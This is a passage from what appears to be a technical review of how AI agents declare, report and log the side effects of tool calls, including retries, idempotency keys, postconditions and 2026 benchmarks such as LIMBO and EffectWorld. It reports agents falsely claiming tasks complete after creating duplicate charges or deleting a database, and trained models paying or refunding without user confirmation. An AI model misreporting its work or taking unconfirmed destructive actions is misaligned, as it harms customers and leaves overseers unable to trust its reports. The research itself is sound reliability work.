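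Waghmare and Sufi address this by letting a call's class change during a session. Once the agent has read data, their software raises the class to R4 for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether to add annotations that servers evaluate at runtime, and whether tool responses should carry annotations as well as tool definitions.

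Another objection is that a reversible action can still do harm. If the billing agent suspends Ms Okafor's account at noon and fully restores it at five, she still can't use it all afternoon. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and treat reversibility as separate from severity and authorization. Their scale still mixes them to some extent, since a change to access or availability is R3 even when the technical recovery is easy. A one-line thank-you email, by contrast, is R4 but does no harm, so a gate based only on reversibility will request approvals that people soon learn to give without reading. Declarations also need some measure of the stakes, such as the amount of money or number of people affected.

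Declarations can also go out of date. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools may change. The server can notify subscribed clients of changes, and each list includes a limit on how long a client may reuse it (five minutes in the specification's example). Neither mechanism helps if a hosted tool starts behaving differently while its name, description and hints stay the same. If a payment company shortened its cancellation period from a day to an hour, a declaration that still listed a day could lead a gate to approve refunds it should have flagged.

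Waghmare and Sufi propose writing declarations that a test could prove wrong. A declaration should name the affected state, the acting party's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which that action works. The business can then repeat the test whenever the tool changes, or on a schedule if the tool is a service whose changes it can't see. It could also treat any tool whose definition has changed as unrecognized, and therefore R4, until someone reviews it.

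Trofimov and Novikov object to a single scale. They list five properties of an operation that don't reduce to "reversible" and "irreversible": whether it is idempotent, whether it has an inverse, when its effects reach the outside world and who controls that, whether it does the same thing every time, and whether it *commutes* with other operations, meaning their order makes no difference. Adding $40 of credit to an account commutes with adding $10 but is not idempotent, while deleting a record is idempotent but does not commute with an operation that changes the same record.

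Commutativity is especially hard to put in a label because it is a property of a pair of operations and can depend on the state. For example, refunds of $40 and $100 on a $200 charge both succeed in either order. On Ms Okafor's $120 charge, only the first to arrive succeeds, because Stripe won't refund more than the original amount. A label on the refund tool therefore can't be right for both charges.

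A declaration can also record several properties separately instead of using a single scale. The protocol's hints are separate, and EffectWorld separates its idempotence flag and footprints from its effect types. Waghmare and Sufi include optional fields for disclosure, compensation and time limits on undo. Footprints also allow a cautious test of whether the order of two calls matters, based on the rule a compiler uses to decide which expressions it may swap. Two refunds on one charge write to the same resource, so the test would flag both pairs, including the harmless pair on the $200 charge, but an unnecessary check does less harm than a missed conflict.

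Separate fields are not enough if each one is too coarse. Trofimov and Novikov find that the protocol's hints cannot fully express any of the capabilities needed to prevent their eight anomalies. For example, a trusted server can use the idempotent hint to mark a timed-out call as harmless to repeat. If the call is not idempotent, the runtime must check what the first attempt did, but no hint indicates whether the service offers a way to look that up.

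## Theory into specification: reporting what a call did and keeping the record

A declaration covers every call a tool might make. After a call has run, a safety check needs details of that call, such as which charge the agent refunded and whether the payment company has confirmed it. A status code doesn't contain these details and can mislead. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask a question before acting, with the input closed so that nobody could answer. In 18 cases (11.5%), the program skipped the requested action and still returned status 0, the usual code for success. One cleanup command, for example, removed nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that tools should report what a call did as well as how it ended.

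### The fields of an effect report

None of the 2026 proposals described here contains everything a gate would need, but together they suggest eight fields:

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Committed, unknown, or ended without effect | Decide whether to continue, retry or wait |
| Operation | An identity for the job, which stays the same across retries | Recognize a repeat |
| Objects changed | The accounts, files or records affected | Find conflicts and the people affected |
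| Before and after | Old and new values, or version numbers | Restore the old state, or notice a later edit |
| Commit point | When the effect became durable or visible | Judge whether anyone can still stop it |
| Visibility | Who can see the change | Judge whether undoing it is enough |
| Undo | The action, who can take it, and the deadline | Classify how recoverable the call is |
| Evidence | What the tool read back, from where and when | Judge how far to trust the other fields |

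Most of these appear in Agent-First Tooling, the interface model that Wang tests. Its structured results carry the status, references to objects and a summary of effects. Other parts of the interface supply the commit point, the means of compensation, and evidence with a note of how fresh it is. Wang treats structured output as a way to carry this information, not as a safeguard in itself, and acknowledges that the evidence that it helps on its own is weaker than the evidence for mechanisms such as idempotency.

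The operation field matters because a retry can be a valid call. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) compares two ways of checking 156 test histories. A checker given only the rules for individual calls rejected 6 of them. A checker also given the job each call belonged to rejected 20, which matched the correct answer for every task. The 14 histories that only the second checker rejected broke no rule about calls, but they repeated a job that was already complete.

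Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, divide the use of a tool into six phases: search for the object, resolve any ambiguity, preview the action, execute it, verify the result and recover from errors. They built 85 tools for a business system, 45 of which only read data. Of the 85, 25 support a preview and 13 support verification. Every response has the same format, with a true-or-false `ok` field, a plain-language summary, references to objects, evidence, suggested next actions and a confidence score.

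That format has no standard place for the old values, the commit point or the means of undo. Its `ok` field also has no value for a call whose outcome is unknown, and the confidence score is a poor substitute. The score is weighted 30% on the tool author's estimate and 70% on the tool's success rate over its last 100 calls. It therefore describes how the tool usually performs, so a gate can't use it to determine whether this refund went through.

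Trofimov and Novikov group the guarantees that a tool's interface should offer into three families of contract. The eight fields fit into these families, but each family also needs something that no report can provide:

| Contract family | Relevant fields | What the service must also offer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about outcomes | Status, operation, evidence | A safe way to repeat the call, or an authoritative lookup |
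| Control over an effect's life cycle | Commit point, undo | A quote or hold beforehand, and compensation with a clear test of success |
| Coordination with others | Objects, before and after, visibility | Rules on which operations can run in either order, and a mediator for the rest |

### Checking that the intended result holds

A *postcondition* is a statement that should be true once a call has succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* puts a wrapper around each tool. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper reads the world state and tests the postcondition, which returns true, false or unknown. Because the test only reads state, the wrapper can repeat it safely.

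Finding that an object exists is not enough, because a call can create a record and fail before filling it in. The paper's condition for an invoice therefore requires the row to exist, its invoice number to match and its amount to match. A similar condition for Ms Okafor's refund would be:

```
refund exists  ∧  charge = 7731  ∧  amount = $40  ∧  refunds for this operation = 1
```

Without the last part, the condition would still hold after a double refund.

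The tests used a simulated environment and one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs in each setting. At the highest rate of injected faults, the share of runs with duplicate effects fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying produced fewer duplicates (about 20%) than checking and then retrying (about 28%).

A postcondition checks only the changes someone thought to specify. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update succeeds, but a database trigger (a rule that runs automatically when data changes) also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Reading the invoice back confirms the update but doesn't reveal the notification.

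Their runtime compares all the changes within a declared boundary with the changes the business approved. The result is "exact" if they match and "diverged" if they don't. If the runtime cannot establish that it detected every change within the boundary, the result is "indeterminate", even if the changes it detected look right. An effect report should likewise state what its evidence does not cover.

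### A refund reported in full, and the same refund after a timeout

The effect report for Ms Okafor's refund, extended to all eight fields, might read:

```
status:         committed
operation:      complaint 311, refund
attempt:        1, with key 311-a (service keeps it at least 24 hours)
changed:        charge 7731, amount refunded: $0 -> $40
                company's Stripe balance: reduced by $40
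still pending:  payment to the customer's bank, which may fail
commit point:   14:02:07, when Stripe created refund 5519
visible to:     company staff
                customer 2208 (Ms Okafor), by email: assumed from settings
undo:           not available through this tool
                staff may be able to cancel from the dashboard; deadline unknown
compensation:   a new $40 charge, which she would have to pay
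evidence:       refund 5519, read back at 14:02:09
                charge matches: true    amount matches: true
                only one refund for this operation: true
```

"Committed" applies only to the refund instruction, and the money may still come back. A gate that read only the status line might let the agent delete her contact details too early, so the pending payment needs its own line. The email line is marked "assumed" because the tool has read the account settings but not the email. Trofimov and Novikov recommend this kind of distinction for contracts, where treating an assumed property as established can cause a failure.

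If the request times out instead, most of the fields change:

```
status:         unknown
operation:      complaint 311, refund
attempt:        1, with key 311-a (service keeps it at least 24 hours)
changed:        unknown; at most, charge 7731 refunded by $40
still pending:  the request itself, which may take effect later
commit point:   unknown
visible to:     unknown; the customer may receive an email
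undo:           none until the outcome is known
compensation:   none until the outcome is known
evidence:       sent 14:01:58; no reply by 14:02:28
                lookup at 14:02:40 found no refund; this does not prove failure
next step:      repeat with key 311-a and the same arguments, or ask Stripe
```

If the status were "failed", a gate could release the $40 it had reserved, and the agent could send a fresh request with a new key or tell Ms Okafor that she won't be paid. All of these would be mistakes if the original request had gone through. The "at most" line gives the gate the worst case for its running total. The report should change to "ended without effect" only on evidence that meets the standard Liu and colleagues set for a retry without a key.

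A wrapper can report an unknown outcome as a failure even when its own check distinguishes the two. In the algorithm published in *Verified Tool Calls*, the wrapper returns "failure" to the agent if every check returns "unknown" until the permitted attempts run out.

### The life of a record entry

The effect record works best as an *append-only log*, where the runtime adds entries but never edits or deletes old ones. Reading an effect's entries in order gives its current state. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) computes everything this way and links each entry to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, so an auditor can detect later tampering.

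The log for the timed-out refund might look like this:

```
1  14:01:50   proposed      refund $40 on charge 7731, for complaint 311
2  14:01:52   staged        $40 reserved; key 311-a saved; awaiting release
3  14:01:58   sent          attempt 1
4  14:02:28   unknown       no reply after 30 seconds
5  14:20:00   committed     took effect 14:03:15; source: refund 5519
6  next day   compensated   customer paid a new $40 charge, no. 7802
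```

**Proposed** means only that the model asked for the call. In a test run in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent's request to settle a permission named the wrong person as settling it. The simulated system refused the request, and its state did not change. Logging the proposal as an effect would record a forbidden change that never happened, and logging only effects would omit the attempt.

**Staged** means that the runtime is holding the effect back. *AtomicFaaS* (Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for short cloud programs that does this with confirmation emails. The program gets a placeholder reply and carries on, and the system sends the email only if the program finishes successfully. An agent's record has to show a held email as staged, not sent.

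The runtime should write the "sent" entry before it sends the request. Heisterberg and colleagues point out that a crash may then leave an entry for an effect that never happened, but never an effect without an entry. After a restart, the runtime treats any "sent" entry without a reply as unknown. *L3M* (2026), an agent runtime, also writes the entry first and lets only one process write to the log. Arslan objects to logs written alongside the effect because a crash between the action and the log entry leaves a gap where an investigator would look.

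**Committed** should come with the service's reply, since a later undo may need a detail from it, such as a reservation number.

An **unknown** outcome is temporary if the service can report whether the effect occurred. In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the runtime look up the operation's key. If the service has applied the effect, it returns the receipt. If it confirms that no effect exists, the runtime may retry after checking that the agent still has permission. Otherwise the entry stays pending. Without this recovery step, their system produced no unsafe effects but failed to finish 6 of 60 legitimate jobs.

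**Compensated** means that another call, with its own entries, has made up for the effect. As *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) puts it, later entries cannot make the original effect "unhappen", so entry 5 stays in the log after entry 6.

The label also covers only one effect. In a case from *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a user cancelled a job after part of it had taken effect in an outside ledger. The agent compensated for the ledger entry and confirmed that the entry's status was "compensated", but it finished without changing the code, which also needed work, and failed the task.

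### What happened and what the runtime knew

Entry 5 contains two times. The refund took effect at 14:03:15, and the runtime registered it at 14:20. These times need separate fields, as in Trofimov and Novikov's effect histories, because an effect either happened or did not, and "unknown" describes only the runtime's information about it.

If the record had only a single status field and the runtime overwrote "unknown" with "committed", it would look as though the agent knew at 14:10 that the refund had gone through. Someone reviewing a second refund sent at 14:10 needs to see what evidence the agent had then. The runtime can't observe the world directly, so the "took effect" field also needs a source, in this case the payment company's refund record.

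The runtime should fill in these fields from tool evidence, not from the model's account of what it did. Zhang and colleagues call an agent's report of its own effects "self-attestation". In their design, the business states the approved changes, a registered interface to the database or service supplies the evidence, and the runtime compares the two.

Agents' own accounts of what they did have been unreliable. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of runs where they had duplicated an effect. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a script that deleted a database and returned status 0. The agent then reported that the data was still there.

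A runtime also can't rely on the model to check what happened after an ambiguous reply. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gave agents such a reply in 310 test runs. By a rough measure based on tool names, the agents called a designated checking tool before any repeat of the operation in only 60 of those runs. A runtime can check automatically and add the result to the log.

### Where to keep the record

The record can be in the conversation, in a store the runtime controls, or in the service's own ledger, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

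| | Conversation | Runtime's store | Service's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | May lose identifiers and amounts | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Crash of the agent's process | Lost unless saved elsewhere | Survives if stored outside the process before each call | Unaffected |
| Restart | Only what the runtime reloads | Available | Available, if the agent can find the right entry |
| Outcome of a lost reply | Not included | "Unknown" | Usually included, sometimes after a delay |
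| Refused proposals and approvals | Included until summarised | Included | Mostly absent |

Long conversations exceed what a model can read at once, so runtimes replace older parts with summaries. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a summary can drop the exact identifier, date or handle that a later action needs and still score well on tests of general recall. For example, "Refunded the customer in May" is a fair summary of Ms Okafor's case, but it lacks the identifier needed to look up the refund.

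A store held by the runtime avoids this, provided that it is separate from the process that might crash. It also has to stay out of any rollback, since restoring an agent from a checkpoint would otherwise erase the entries for effects that remain in the world. Heisterberg and colleagues keep their log outside the running program, and a separate process uses it to compensate after a crash. (Their prototype has only one copy of the log, which they would replicate in real use.)

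The service's ledger is the best source on whether a refund happened, but it doesn't record why. Ding and colleagues argue that an outside effect must remain traceable to the internal records that authorized it, and the payment company has no access to those. Its ledger also covers only its own effects, so the record of a job that involves a refund, an email and a deletion would be spread over three ledgers.

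It seems sensible to keep the log in the runtime's store, save each operation's key there before the call, and use the key to fill any gaps in the log from the service's ledger. The conversation then needs only a short extract of the log, which the runtime can regenerate after each summary.

### Previews and dry runs

A preview, or *dry run*, is an effect report written in advance. In Pan and Hou's preview phase, the tool returns the predicted changes and a risk assessment, and a person can approve the changes before the tool makes them. For the refund, a preview could show that $40 is within the charge's remaining balance and that Ms Okafor will get an email. The preview belongs in the log under "proposed", marked as a prediction, so that the runtime can later compare it with what the call did.

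Predictions go out of date. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a business blocks a supplier after someone has approved a payment to it. They tie each approval to a particular version of the task's state, so any relevant change cancels the approval. A provisional hold is firmer than a price quote, but it is also an effect, so Trofimov and Novikov want its terms to cover who can see it, when it expires and how to release it.

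A preview can also miss effects that only real execution causes, such as the notification for invoice 4711. Where the database allows it, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by running the real update inside a transaction, forcing any delayed triggers to run, and inspecting all the changes before committing or rolling back. The changes are then observed rather than predicted, but this requires a system that can keep them private until they are committed. A typical email service can't do this because it has no state between "not sent" and "sent".

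Some outcomes depend on people, and Trofimov and Novikov note that an agent negotiating for a user cannot learn the other side's reaction without making an offer. Even a program's behaviour can be hard to predict. Yang and colleagues tried to predict which commands would stop to wait for input, using examples from 668 families of software packages. On unfamiliar families, their best predictor had an average precision (a score with a maximum of 1) of 0.477 for one kind of input connection and 0.395 for another. They concluded that the runtime has to detect such waits while the command runs.

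Finally, a preview may itself have an effect. *Authority at Commit Time* counts sending protected data across a trust boundary as an effect, even in a nominally read-only call. If the billing agent sends Ms Okafor's details to an outside service for a dry run, cancelling the job does not undo the disclosure.

### Cost, effort and wrong reports

Fuller reports use more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. Pan and Hou's responses average 320 tokens, compared with 80 for an ordinary response. In their test of 50 tasks, average use per task rose from 1,840 tokens to 2,520. Another table in the paper lists a net *saving* of 680 tokens per task, exactly the size of the measured increase, so the measured figures seem more reliable. Success rose from 64% to 88%, but the new tools also accepted descriptions in place of exact identifiers, so the reports may account for only part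 of the improvement.

Much of this overhead is avoidable, because a gate can read the full report from the runtime's store while the model gets only the status and anything unusual. Heisterberg and colleagues found that logging itself added only about one millisecond per call, but that under heavy traffic it cut a server's throughput from 500 requests per second to 300.

The work for tool makers is harder to avoid. *Verified Tool Calls* acknowledges that software cannot infer a postcondition from the call alone, so someone has to write one for each task. Heisterberg and colleagues propose a shared catalogue of undo actions for a whole platform, which would spare each developer from writing the same code. In their trip-booking example, handwritten undo code lengthened the program from 56 lines to 93. A business could also start with the tools that move money, contact people or delete data,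 since a detailed report on a calendar search would rarely change a decision.

The most serious objection is that reports can be wrong. A wrong report may lead a gate to allow a call that it would have flagged if the tool had returned only "OK". Reading the result back through a separate route catches some errors, and the runtime can mark an effect as unknown when the report and the read-back disagree. This comparison misses any error that appears in both. Arslan's lending system evaluates each loan using the amount the agent declares. If the model takes 4,000 from a request for 40,000, every check passes and the log records a loan of 4,000. In two stress tests that approved every application, the system paid loans whose declared amounts were lower than the customers had requested, four in one test and three in the other.

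## Controlled experiments: changing the interface and training the model

Fuller declarations and reports take work to build, so it matters whether a better model would do just as well without them. Experimenters studied this question in 2026 by keeping the model fixed and changing its tools, giving many models the same tools, or training a model on tools with declared effects.

### The same task through two interfaces

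Wang's benchmark, AFT-Bench, compares pairs of runs that differ only in their interface. Both runs have the same task, starting data, injected fault and model, and their tools perform the same business operations. In one set of tasks, the service carries out a request and prepares a reply, which the test software then drops. One interface shows the agent a plain timeout and has no protection against repeats. The other gives each operation an identity, so that a repeat does not produce a second effect.

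The benchmark scores each run from the stored data, not from the agent's closing message. Stopping counts as correct when the task requires it, for instance if the agent has lost permission since making its plan.

Wang first ran the tests with a fixed program instead of a language model to check that the faults occurred as intended, then froze the tasks, faults and measures. The main tests used Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks and produced 2,385 rows of results.

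| Change to the interface | Problem it addresses | Pairs | Average gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool descriptions only when needed | Catalogues of up to 1,000 tools | 72 | 4,013 fewer tokens (1,976 to 6,231) |
| A way to resume a call | Brief interruption | 72 | 100 points more recoveries |
| Call status stored outside the agent's process | The process loses its state | 72 | 100 points more recoveries |
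| Effect-aware calls | Reply lost after the effect | 72 | 56.9 points fewer duplicate effects (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Stronger conditions on writes | Data or permissions have changed | 72 | 50.0 points fewer unsafe commits (30.6 to 68.1) |
| Verification of the result | Reply gives the wrong outcome | 144 | 27.8 points fewer false final claims (18.1 to 37.5) |

An unsafe commit is a change that the agent should have abandoned, such as an update based on an old version of a record. Duplicates decreased in a net 41 of the 72 pairs.

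These effects are large, but Wang chose faults that the interfaces were designed to handle. The figures apply only when such a fault occurs and don't measure how often that happens. If one refund in 1,000 loses its reply, a 56.9-point reduction would prevent about six duplicates in every 10,000 refunds. The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the two gains of 100 points, because an agent can't resume a call through an interface that has no way to resume one.

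The effect-aware interface includes idempotency as well as information about effects. Idempotency prevents the duplicate whether or not the agent understands the situation, so the experiment shows that the combination works but not how much a description of the effects would achieve by itself.

Wang repeated the main safety tests with SQLite, a database that stores its data on disk. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe commits, while the effect-aware ones produced none. This makes it less likely that the results came from a quirk of the simulation, though a payment company's systems could still behave differently.

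### Which gains depended on the model

Resuming calls and storing their status outside the process helped all three models equally, but verification helped only two. It cut false final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled figure of 27.8 points is the average of these three results, so it doesn't describe any of the models well.

GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence from verification but gained nothing from it, because its cautious reporting of outcomes already avoided the false claims the test was designed to detect. Effect-aware calls also prevented fewer duplicates for GPT than for the other two models. Wang treats these comparisons between models as exploratory because they use only eight groups of tasks.

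Another test used partly completed jobs where the reply overstated how much had been done. In this test, verification improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points across 27 pairs.

### Nine models and a ledger of effects

Li's benchmark, LIMBO, covers more models and more ways for a call to go wrong. It simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. The test software injects a fault into one of these writes, and a ledger records every effect that commits. A double charge still counts after a refund, because the customer was charged twice.

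Only 2 of the 11 kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key. Some lookups are up to date, some lag by two or three minutes, and one social platform has no lookup. The agent can also wait, or ask a simulated colleague who knows what happened and replies after 15 simulated minutes.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models that were available in September 2026. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate effect for the six frontier models and for two weaker ones. (It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.)

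| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight and took effect later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models usually check whether a write took effect before sending it again, which is enough when only the reply is missing. When a write had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and created a duplicate in 0.6%, so they aren't simply reluctant to act.

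Checking whether an action took effect doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still being processed. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, found nothing and published again. The original post then appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, and the agent reported the task as complete. When GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault, it looked for the post and then asked the colleague instead of guessing, and the post appeared only once.

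Models differ in this kind of restraint. The duplicate rate for requests in flight ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. For double delivery, where only a key on the first attempt helps, the rate was almost the same for every frontier model.

### How much the model and the tool each explain

To compare the influence of the model and the tool, Li measured how well three factors predict duplicates: the language model, the kind of fault, and the *tool contract*. The contract covers whether a write is idempotent, whether it accepts a key, and how an agent can look up its effects. Li added the factors in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the prediction. This gives each factor a share of the variation that the three explain together.

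| | Faults that a lookup resolves | Faults that a lookup can't resolve | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53% | 8% | 9% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% | 36% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| Episodes with a duplicate | 11% | 66% | 38% |

The first column covers lost replies, misleading errors and batches that only partly ran. The second covers requests in flight and double deliveries. The model is the largest factor for one group of faults and a small factor for the other, but the combined column makes it look as if the model hardly matters.

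These shares depend on which models and tools a study includes. In a second experiment that used only frontier models, the model's share for faults that a lookup resolves was 39%, and the contract's was 42%. Strong models behave alike, so there is less difference between them to explain. Li decided to separate the two groups of faults after planning the study, so the split is exploratory, although the duplicate rates show the same pattern.

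In a more direct test, Li changed the contract so that every non-idempotent write could accept a key, and described the new option in the tool descriptions. Nothing else changed. Four models attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

Most of the remaining duplicates came from missing keys. None of the 432 attempts to resend an in-flight request with its original key produced a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 attempts where the first request had no key. A runtime can prevent this by attaching a key to every first attempt, rather than relying on the agent to do it. With such a runtime, agents finished the task without duplicates in 99% of episodes.

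An idempotency key helps only if the service recognizes it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows, dropping the replies to completed writes. Attaching keys to every write reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the services kept track of keys. Those three produced no duplicates. Five services had no protection of any kind, and all 400 trials on them ended with a duplicate, with or without a key.

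### Why a slow lookup did worse than none

In episodes where a write had taken effect or was about to, frontier models duplicated it 31% of the time when the lookup lagged and 28% when the lookup was up to date, but only 13% on the platform with no lookup.

This is because agents without a lookup asked the colleague for help in 87% of these episodes, and the colleague knew the answer. Agents with a lookup usually relied on it, even when it could not yet show the effect.

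Waiting for the documented lag did not solve the problem. Suppose an agent emails Ms Okafor, the Sent folder lags by two minutes, and the timeout comes after 30 seconds:

| Seconds after sending | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends the email |
| 30 | The agent gets a timeout and decides to wait two minutes |
| 90 | The email goes out |
| 150 | The agent looks in the Sent folder, finds nothing and sends the email again |
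| 210 | The first email appears in the Sent folder |

The agent counts two minutes from the timeout, but the lag starts when the email goes out, and the agent doesn't know when that is. In the episodes with a request in flight, 123 agents waited at least a minute before retrying, and all 123 created a duplicate, nearly always on a service with a slow lookup.

Lag in the lookup also causes duplicates when no write is still pending. When only the reply was lost and the agent checked before resending the write, the duplicate rate was 13.4% with a lagging lookup and 0.8% with an up-to-date one.

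These results don't justify removing slow lookups, because the low figure comes from one platform and depends on a colleague who always answers correctly. A better remedy is to tell the agent what a lookup can't show. When Li removed the notes about lag from the tool descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% of episodes. Adding a warning that a write was "not idempotent" did not help, and the duplicate rate was 24%. Agents seem to have used the timing information, whereas the warning gave them nothing further to do. Each comparison used 216 episodes.

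### What waiting costs

Li also tested software that delays any repeat of a write whose outcome is uncertain. It waits until a set time plus the documented lag has passed since the original request, then checks whether the original took effect before sending the repeat. In one version of the test, requests in flight always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

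The table shows how often four models finished the task with no duplicate, and the average length of an episode in simulated minutes.

| Policy | Success, 90-second delay | Minutes | Success, varying delay | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
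| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| No added wait, keys available | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting two minutes worked better than offering keys, because agents sometimes omitted the key from their first attempt. A service could therefore give its users a good remedy just by documenting a two-minute limit. When delays varied, even an hour's wait worked worse than keys and made episodes about 55 times as long. The exact figures depend on the delays Li simulated, so a business would need data on its own provider's delays to pick a waiting time.

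### Agents that report success anyway

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% they also left the report's field for uncertain outcomes empty. Someone who read only the reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Agents showed no sign of taking more care when mistakes were permanent. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write without checking in 9.6% of episodes and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference may be due to chance.

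The choice of runtime made little difference. Duplicate rates were between 26% and 30% in three commercial agent runtimes and in Li's own simple one. But silently retrying failed calls is a serious problem, because if a reply is lost, the runtime repeats the completed action before the model sees any error. Adding such retries cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%.

Li's services are simulated and the tasks are fairly short. Every task also ended with a sentence asking the agent to do each action exactly once, which few real users would write. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup resolves and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight, so the main results probably understate the problem for ordinary instructions.

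### Training a small model on declared effects

EffectWorld, the simulated office and shop built by Kovalenko and Redchych, tests whether a model can learn to act on the effects of its tools. It measures whether a *trace*, the record of an agent's calls and messages in one task, is effect-safe. As before, a trace is effect-safe if the agent gets confirmation for every destructive call, never repeats a write that isn't idempotent, and reads before every write. For example, the billing agent's trace is effect-safe if it reads Ms Okafor's charge, proposes a $40 refund, gets a yes and issues the refund once.

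A program called a *replay verifier* checks whether a trace qualifies. It reruns the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the simulated world and compares them with the tools' declarations. The agent succeeds only if it also reaches the goal, gives the required facts in its answer and changes nothing else.

An agent can do the wrong thing and still produce an effect-safe trace. The simulated user agrees to every proposal it recognizes, including a proposal to email the wrong person, and the verifier accepts this agreement as confirmation. In some tests, the user asked for a reply to someone who had never written. The agent noticed and proposed another recipient, and the simulated user agreed. The separate check of the goal can catch such errors, which the three conditions miss.

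Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 6,000 correct office traces and 15,000 public examples of tool use. The model received each tool's name, description and arguments, but not its declared effect. The model's instructions included the rules of conduct in plain language.

| Test | Tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
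| Office, same kinds of task as in training | 498 | 53% | 99% |
| Office, with new kinds of task and irrelevant tools added | 775 | 52% | 81% |
| Online shop, with tools absent from training | 547 | 74% | 83% |

On the first test, the untrained model made 94 destructive calls without asking, and the trained one made none. On the second, violations of the three conditions fell from 0.15 to 0.004 per task.

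Even after training, the model never asked which contact the user meant when two shared a first name. Adding examples of wrong actions to the training data, with objectives that discourage them, did not improve overall success. One version trained this way made only 5 unconfirmed calls in the shop, but its success rate there was 67%, compared with 84% for a version that had the same extra training without the wrong actions.

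### Asking first with unfamiliar tools

In the shop test, the habit of asking before a destructive call mostly did not carry over to new tools. The untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in 547 tasks, and the trained model did so 24 times, although it succeeded more often overall.

Success at buying an item fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, depending on the version of the training data. In about half or more of these tasks, the trained models paid without asking. When the simulated user was unhappy with the wording of an answer, a model sometimes placed the order again. The models also changed an order's delivery address without first reading the order, and success on that task fell from 88% to between 38% and 45%.

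Three other small models showed the same pattern after training, with unconfirmed calls rising from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. But the untrained versions completed at most 14% of the shop tasks, so they had few opportunities to pay for anything.

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had tied the habit to the names of the office tools. Another experiment suggests that training can create this kind of dependence. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced the name of one tool at a time with a meaningless code. The accuracy of a model trained on examples fell from about 82% to between 41% and 57%. The untrained model's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points, from 29% to between 19% and 23%.

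To make the model rely less on tool names, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote each tool's effect and idempotence into its description. They also gave the office tools different names in a third of the office traces. After training on this data, the model made 19 unconfirmed calls in the shop, down from 24, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but the untrained model still asked for confirmation more reliably. The experiment changed the descriptions and the names together, so it can't show how much the descriptions contributed.

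Other changes to the training data made the problem worse. Examples that taught the model to decline when no tool fitted the request raised unconfirmed calls to 64. The same examples improved the model's score on an outside test of that skill, so a developer could not have detected the problem with payments from that score.

All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results might not hold for larger ones. The tools in EffectWorld never time out, so the training doesn't cover uncertain outcomes.

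Declarations may be more useful to a gate than to the model here. The verifier found all 24 unconfirmed calls by using the tools' declarations and the record of what the user had agreed to. A gate with the same information could have stopped each one before the shop took any money, whatever the model had learned about names.

### When a better model is enough

A better model is often enough when reliable evidence exists and the agent only has to look for it. Frontier models almost never duplicated a write in LIMBO when only the reply was lost, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not need Wang's verification to avoid false claims. Instructions still matter in these cases. Without the request to do everything exactly once, duplicates on faults that a lookup resolves rose from 4% to 7% for frontier models and from 29% to 51% for weaker models.

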